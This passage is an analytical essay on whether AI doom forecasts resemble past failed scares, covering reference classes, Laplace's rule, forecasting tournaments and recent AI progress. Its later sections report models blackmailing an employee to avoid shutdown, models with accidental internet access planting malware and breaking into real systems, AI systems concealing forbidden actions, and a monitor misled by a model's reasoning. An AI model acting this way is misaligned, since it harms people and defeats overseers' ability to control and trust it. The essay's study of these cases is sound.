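AI doom is a forecast that the world will end, and all such forecasts have failed so far. It is also a warning about a technology, and 18 of Mazur's 31 warnings were right, although only in the sense that the technology harmed people. One could also compare superhuman AI to the arrival of a more capable competitor. Several other human species existed when modern humans spread out of Africa, and all have since disappeared. The peoples of the Americas lost most of their land and population after Europeans came, though disease did much of the killing.

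The third comparison is the most alarming, but people who fear AI also choose their examples with hindsight. Rats, dogs and wheat have benefited greatly from the arrival of humans. Japan responded to the American warships that came in 1853 by building its own industrial economy.

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate arguing about which comparisons to use. Hanson grouped advanced AI with the few changes that had transformed the whole economy. He estimated that world output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming had sped up growth about 280-fold, and industry a further 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

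Hanson used the outside view to forecast dramatic growth, but he expected it to spread through the economy, much as industrial growth had, rather than leave one machine in charge of everything.

Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works well for repeated events with the same causes, such as students guessing when they will finish their homework. He thought a machine that could redesign its own mind would be different because the inventor itself would be improving, whereas people had invented both farming and industry with much the same brains. He cited precedents, including the origin of life and the evolution of human intelligence, mainly to show that old rules sometimes stop applying. He didn't think they were alike enough to calculate a rate from them.

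Hanson objected that people can't check a theory about something unprecedented unless they build the theory from ideas that have already worked elsewhere. This is a good objection, because if builders could call every kitchen extension unprecedented, nobody would learn from the ones that finished late. But Hanson also had to decide which features of AI mattered before he could compare it with farming and industry, and he couldn't settle that from the growth figures.

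Trusting a reference class with a perfect record but only a handful of cases can also produce a false alarm, as it did with swine flu in 1976. In January of that year, a new strain made twelve American soldiers ill, and one of them died. Hansen and Tickner report that officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. The virus also resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated and a few people died as a result of the programme, but the epidemic never came. The case is one of four genuine false alarms in Hansen and Tickner's study.

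People don't have to choose only one class. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that failed prophecies are the right comparison for AI, which would make the risk 0.5%. They give the other 10% to the arrival of a stronger competitor, which they think would make it 30%. Their overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the comparison they consider unlikely to be right. They could add hundreds more failed prophecies to the list, until the first risk was practically zero, and the total would still be 3%.

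### Twenty failures or two hundred

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a simple way to turn a record like this into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, his rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen in the next case as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For catastrophes that have never happened, *s* is zero. After 20 failed forecasts, the chance that the next one is right is 1/22, or about 5%, and after 200 it is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

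The rule is correct if every case has the same unknown chance of coming true, the cases don't affect one another, and before seeing any of them you considered every possible value of that chance equally likely. You also have to count all the cases. None of these conditions is very plausible for failed scares. An oil shortage has little in common with a swarm of tiny machines, and critics chose the cases because they had failed.

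The cases are also not independent. Ehrlich's forecast of famines and the forecast of collapse in *The Limits to Growth* both relied on the belief that a growing population would run short of what it needed. That belief was wrong about food, so several forecasts failed together. If 20 forecasts amount to only five separate ones, the rule gives 1/7, or 14%. On the other hand, the rule starts by assuming that people who predict disaster are as likely to be right 90% of the time as 10%, which few people would believe. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on chances close to zero or one, lowers the figure after 20 independent failures to 2.4%.

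Laplace applied his rule of succession to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understood why it rises could be far more confident than the rule implied. Similarly, a record of failed scares gives a starting estimate to people who know nothing else about the case, and they can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to revise it when they learn more.

Suppose a family's smoke alarm has gone off 20 times, always because of burnt toast. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next alarm means a fire is 1/22, or odds of 1 to 21. This time nobody is making toast, and smoke is coming under the kitchen door. If these signs are 100 times as likely in a real fire as in another false alarm, multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 21, so the chance of a fire is 100/121, or about 83%.

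The same calculation works for AI. The table shows the probability someone would assign to AI doom after finding evidence that is more likely, or less likely, if the prediction of doom is true than if it is false.

| Starting chance | Evidence 10 times as likely if doom is true | 100 times as likely | One tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (20 failures) | 32% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% (200 failures) | 4.7% | 33% | 0.05% |

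Overcoming a record of 200 failures takes strong evidence, but not impossibly strong. A persuasive argument probably isn't enough. Ehrlich had one, supported by compound growth and recent harvests. If false alarms usually come with arguments as good as those for AI doom, a good argument hardly changes the odds that an alarm is real. People who fear AI need a kind of evidence that the earlier forecasters didn't have.

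### Small chances and enormous losses

Even a 0.5% chance seems a lot when everybody might die. Critics can object that this reasoning could justify anything, since people can always imagine a disaster large enough to make up for how unlikely it is. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill a gigantic number of people unless you hand over five dollars. However unlikely you think the threat is, the stranger can make up for it by naming a bigger number.

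Most people would sensibly keep their five dollars, because the stranger almost certainly has no magic powers. A one in 200 chance is far higher than that, and few people would board a plane with a one in 200 chance of crashing. Nor does anyone need to invent gigantic numbers, because 0.5% of the eight billion people now alive is 40 million.

A 0.5% risk would not justify every precaution either. By the rough estimate used earlier for More's argument about ageing, a ten-year delay in AI might lead to 400 million deaths if it also delayed a cure. Even if the delay removed the whole 0.5% risk, it would save only 40 million of the people alive today on average, so More would be right to oppose it. If the risk were 4.5%, the delay would save about 360 million, nearly as many as it might kill. At 14%, the delay would clearly be worthwhile. So it matters a good deal whether somebody starts from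 200 independent failures, 20 or five. Precautions that do less harm could be worth taking in all three cases.

The critics' objection has real force when future generations are counted, because extinction then becomes much worse. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk gives an enormous expected loss if we assume trillions of trillions of future people. But nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a million trillion by judgement alone. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, for example, noticed that when researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction as "1 in so many", the answers were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages.

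### How forecasters have done on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists in the dangers under discussion and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. According to the Institute's announcement of the results, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

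The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, which is what Laplace's rule would give after 261 failed forecasts. One reader of the results thought the argument about AI was mostly over whether to take the inside view or the outside view. But the specialists weren't a neutral sample, because about 42% of them had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

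In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Critics of AI doom can fairly cite these findings, although the superforecasters didn't change their minds either.

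By 2025 the organisers had answers to 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters did badly on AI. An AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

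Over all the questions, though, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. These are outside views too, but they give different answers when something is changing quickly.

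Forecasts made since then have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

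AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

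Todd attributes some of his mistakes to a choice much like the one between reference classes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether to extrapolate the new trend or the older, slower one. He often settled for something in between, but the faster trend continued.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The same people underestimated the result on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points. Some of the people most worried about AI expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI progressing from automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, checked its numerical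 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

Superforecasters were therefore too sceptical about how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't mean they were wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate participants were on the tournament's short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

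Faster progress affects the chance that somebody builds a superhuman AI, which is one part of the estimate. Suppose that in 2022 someone put this chance at 20% by 2100, and thought that such an AI, if built, would have a 2% chance of killing everyone. Their estimate of the risk was 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. If the past four years have persuaded them to raise the first figure to 80%, their estimate becomes 1.6%. To change the 2%, they would need evidence about what such an AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

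## Whether the reasons earlier scares failed apply to AI

Grey goo never appeared because nobody built the machines. Food ran short slowly enough for farmers, plant breeders and parents to adjust. Programmers already knew how to repair the Y2K fault. Evidence that any of these reasons also holds for AI would give critics of AI doom a stronger argument than a list of failed predictions.

| | Famine | Grey goo | Y2K | AI doom |
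|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the danger exist when people gave the warning? | Yes | No | Yes | Capable AI exists, but not one that could overpower everyone |
| How long would people have to react? | Years | Days to months | Years, with a fixed deadline | Nobody knows |
| Did anyone know a remedy? | Partly | Safer designs, on paper | Yes | Only for some faults of today's models |
| Could people learn from failures? | Yes | Only from small ones | Yes | Only from small ones |
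| Who gave the warning? | A biologist and his allies | Enthusiasts for nanotechnology | Engineers and officials | Outsiders, researchers and AI companies' own staff |

Of the earlier scares, grey goo is the most like AI. The two differ in the first row of the table, which lists the main reason grey goo did no harm.

### How much of the feared AI exists

In the January 2026 debate, More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He complained that they had done nothing truly novel. According to Stellar Moments, he also thought they were hitting the limits of scaling, so larger models would bring smaller and smaller improvements.

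Events during the rest of the year counted against this view. Early in 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. The estimate was noisy, but a few months earlier the researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted that models would reach 24 hours only at the end of the year. In July the computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that AI agents could now find and exploit flaws in real software. The computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on fluid flow, which was certainly novel, followed in September.

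Members of the Extropian list also noticed the trend. In *Human extinction outlook*, John Clark (2026) passed on an AI researcher's challenge in *Nature* to anyone who thinks progress has hit a wall: "show it to me in the graphs". Clark added that the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario had moved their date for the Singularity later because progress had been slower than they expected. So AI was improving quickly, but not as quickly as some of the people most worried about it had thought.

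More could still be right that language models won't become superintelligent. Mindplex reports that other participants in the debate saw language models as tools for building the next kind of AI. If those participants are right, the limits of language models would delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

Much of what Yudkowsky fears does not yet exist. To kill or permanently disempower everyone, an AI would have to out-plan governments and companies, probably over months or years, while they tried to stop it. It would also need to manage without the people who run its power stations and make its chips. No known system has shown that it can do this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for failings like blackmail to be catastrophic. They work at Anthropic, so they know its models well but also have a reason to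 find them safe.

Nobody knows how many of the abilities AI still lacks need a new invention and how many will come from more of the same kind of improvement. In 1999 a critic of Yudkowsky's grey goo forecast could point out that no replicator existed even in a laboratory. A critic of AI doom has to argue that AI, which already exists and which companies improve every few months, will stop short of a particular level or be safe when it reaches it.

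### Brakes on a takeoff

More's argument in *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, published in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* on 22 June 2025, doesn't depend on AI stalling. He argued that the economy would absorb even very capable AI slowly, as it had absorbed electricity and the personal computer. Companies have old systems and habits that they can't replace quickly. Software for sharing sales leads, for instance, is little use if the sales staff don't trust each other enough to share them. Countries have different rules, and many people distrust new technology. A superintelligence would have to work with these people and institutions, so More expected a surge of progress rather than an explosion.

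Max More also questioned whether an AI as intelligent as a human would quickly make itself far more intelligent. Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily let it solve harder problems, and he thought further progress would need new insights into what intelligence is.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong such brakes can be. Suppose an AI research project takes ten months, with six months of thinking and writing code and four months of waiting for computers to run the experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the project takes

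6/100 + 4 = 4.06 months

so research goes about two and a half times as fast, rather than 100 times. But if the project originally needed only half a month of waiting, the same AI would make it about 17 times as fast. More's forecast therefore depends a great deal on how much of the work AI can't speed up.

The economy has behaved much as More expected so far. A reader of his August 2025 essay, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by 79% between 1985 and 2020. Annual growth fell from about 2.1% to 1.7%. Someone, apparently More, agreed in a reply that there was no trend towards faster growth and said that AI might change this, but "so far we have seen no sign". The reader's figures end in 2020, before the current chatbots, so we can't infer AI's effect from them. But Todd's review of recent forecasts also found little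 effect on growth.

Most of these brakes slow the use of AI, though, rather than its improvement. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise around a new model, but the model's developer can still train a better one in the meantime. An AI trying to take over wouldn't have to wait for sales departments to trust each other, either. AI companies also face unusually few obstacles to using AI in their own research, since their staff like the technology and can rewrite their own software.

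According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believe they may soon automate AI research, although the signatories admit that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress. AI already does some of the work. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write training examples for other versions of Claude, then revise them. When the researchers left out the last round of revision, the rate of bad behaviour in their tests rose from about 1% to 19%. People still chose the problem, came up with the explanations and decided what to try next. Progress in 2025 also fell short of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose makers expected AI to speed up its own development.

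This evidence supports More against anyone who expects an explosion within days, but is less reassuring about a takeoff that lasts several years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if a century of discoveries and inventions arrived in a decade, and which preparations can't wait until then. Governments took 13 years to agree on a response to the warning about CFCs. If everything else happened ten times as fast, they would need to reach such an agreement in about 16 months.

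Farmers could learn from a bad harvest, but Yudkowsky expects nobody to survive the first failure to control a superintelligence. The extra time from More's brakes would help with this only if smaller failures came first and people learned the right lessons from them.

### What alignment training can repair

Programmers could test a Y2K repair before the date arrived, but there is no such test for an AI more capable than any that exists. In *From Trinity to the Singularity*, an essay from late 2025, More makes a related point when he rejects two comparisons made by people who fear AI. One is to the worry that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists checked beforehand by calculation, and the other is to the ban on CFCs. According to the opening lines on Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* page, More objects that these cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable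 risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain".

Max More is right that AI differs from the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but the difference counts at least as much against his own comparison of AI with volcanoes and overpopulation. It is also an odd reason for calm, because the physicists went ahead with the test only because they could calculate that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

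Researchers can still repair some faults in existing models, as *Teaching Claude Why* shows. In one of its tests, an AI working for a fictional organisation learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers suspected that the models had learned this behaviour partly from science fiction about bad AIs, and that their safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, hadn't covered such situations.

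Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI was behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by instead training the model on conversations in which it advised a *person* facing an ethical dilemma. The model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

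This is good evidence that training can teach a model more than how to pass a particular test, but it also shows how easily training can fail to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas much like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. A later model that had received the broader training also looked fixed on that test, but in unfamiliar situations Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later model.

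Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of cases, the chance that it will pass 1,000 independent tests without a single failure is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. A company that saw 1,000 clean tests therefore couldn't be very confident that the true rate was below 0.3%, and at that rate a million similar situations would produce 3,000 failures. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action, and that they don't fully understand why their methods work. They call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

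Other researchers at Anthropic sound less encouraged. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models and wants to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This is getting more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its recent model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

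Lindsey's team once aimed mainly to fully understand how models work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. These teams may have just found more useful things to do. But their decisions make it less likely that anyone will soon be able to read a model's aims the way a programmer can read a date in code.

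Yudkowsky doubts that even this would be enough. In the debate, he compared it to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and getting smarter all the time. Sandberg was more hopeful. He pointed out that natural selection selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes and then "totally lost control" of humans, who came to value many other things. He thought AI might likewise turn out richer than its makers intended. Falling birth rates are a good example, since people invented and used contraceptives. That was good for us and helped prove Ehrlich wrong, but in the comparison with AI, we are in the position of natural selection.

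### Models that attacked real systems

By late 2026 there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The company had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

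In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library that programmers download from, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped after working out that its target was real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

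Anthropic suggested in July that these were closer to operational failures, because the models apparently thought they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It found that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the harm they might do. Its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

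The incidents show that a capable model can do serious harm that its makers neither wanted nor expected. They also weaken Pinker's argument that clever people would test a powerful AI before giving it control. Nobody at Anthropic meant to give these models internet access, and the accident happened during a test.

But none of the incidents came close to causing extinction. In each case a single model was trying to complete the exercise it was given. Anthropic found no sign that the models worked together, had aims beyond the task, or tried to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky could answer that his argument never required malice. The models did pursue their aims without enough regard for people, but those aims were small and ended with the exercise. Lindsey also mentions incidents other than these four in which AI systems did try to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

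A sceptic might see the episode as evidence of adaptation. Anthropic told the owners of the systems, published its findings, invited METR to investigate, and built a test that recreates the worst incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of test runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. That is real progress, though 30% is still high. The adaptation was also slow, as Anthropic did not discover one January attack until August. One type of monitoring software that Anthropic later tried would have missed the Mythos 5 attack completely, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

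### Who gives the warning

Ehrlich studied butterflies and had no part in breeding the wheat that proved him wrong, whereas many of the people who warn about AI are building it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for ten years, commented that its progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions.

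The letter's signatories requested support for an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, exaggerates this by describing them as urging the US government to slow AI development. The signatories didn't mention extinction, and some of them may think it very unlikely.

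People who understand a technology well can still be wrong about whether it will cause a disaster. The engineers who warned about Y2K were right about the fault, but badly overestimated how many microchips would fail. AI researchers understand how to train models, but none has experience with a superintelligence. Some also went to work on AI because they already feared it, so their warnings aren't entirely independent of Yudkowsky's.

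Critics also suspect AI companies of self-interest. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful, which could attract investors. Large companies might also find strict rules easier to follow than new competitors would. Religion News Service reports that the critic Adam Becker considers most technology experts who invoke apocalyptic AI "grifters". He thinks that even the sincere ones, including Yudkowsky, feed the enthusiasm for AI that they are trying to fight.

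This suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some warnings better than others. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the industry, so he is unlikely to be promoting its products. Extropians, including More, discussed runaway AI in 2000, when there was hardly any money in it. Employees' motives are harder to judge. Many own shares in their companies and could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, but one that bound every company would also protect the leaders from being overtaken. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. That might be an excuse, but companies that sincerely want to slow down face the same pressure. Anthropic's assessment also supports pacing AI development, but it discloses that the company's safety tests had failed, which does little to promote the company.

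The opinions of ordinary researchers are a useful check, because most of them neither run AI companies nor campaign against them. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%, and a different wording produced a median of 10%. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and they answered before most of the progress described here. But their answers are hard to explain as marketing, and the respondents were much less certain of disaster than Ehrlich or Yudkowsky.
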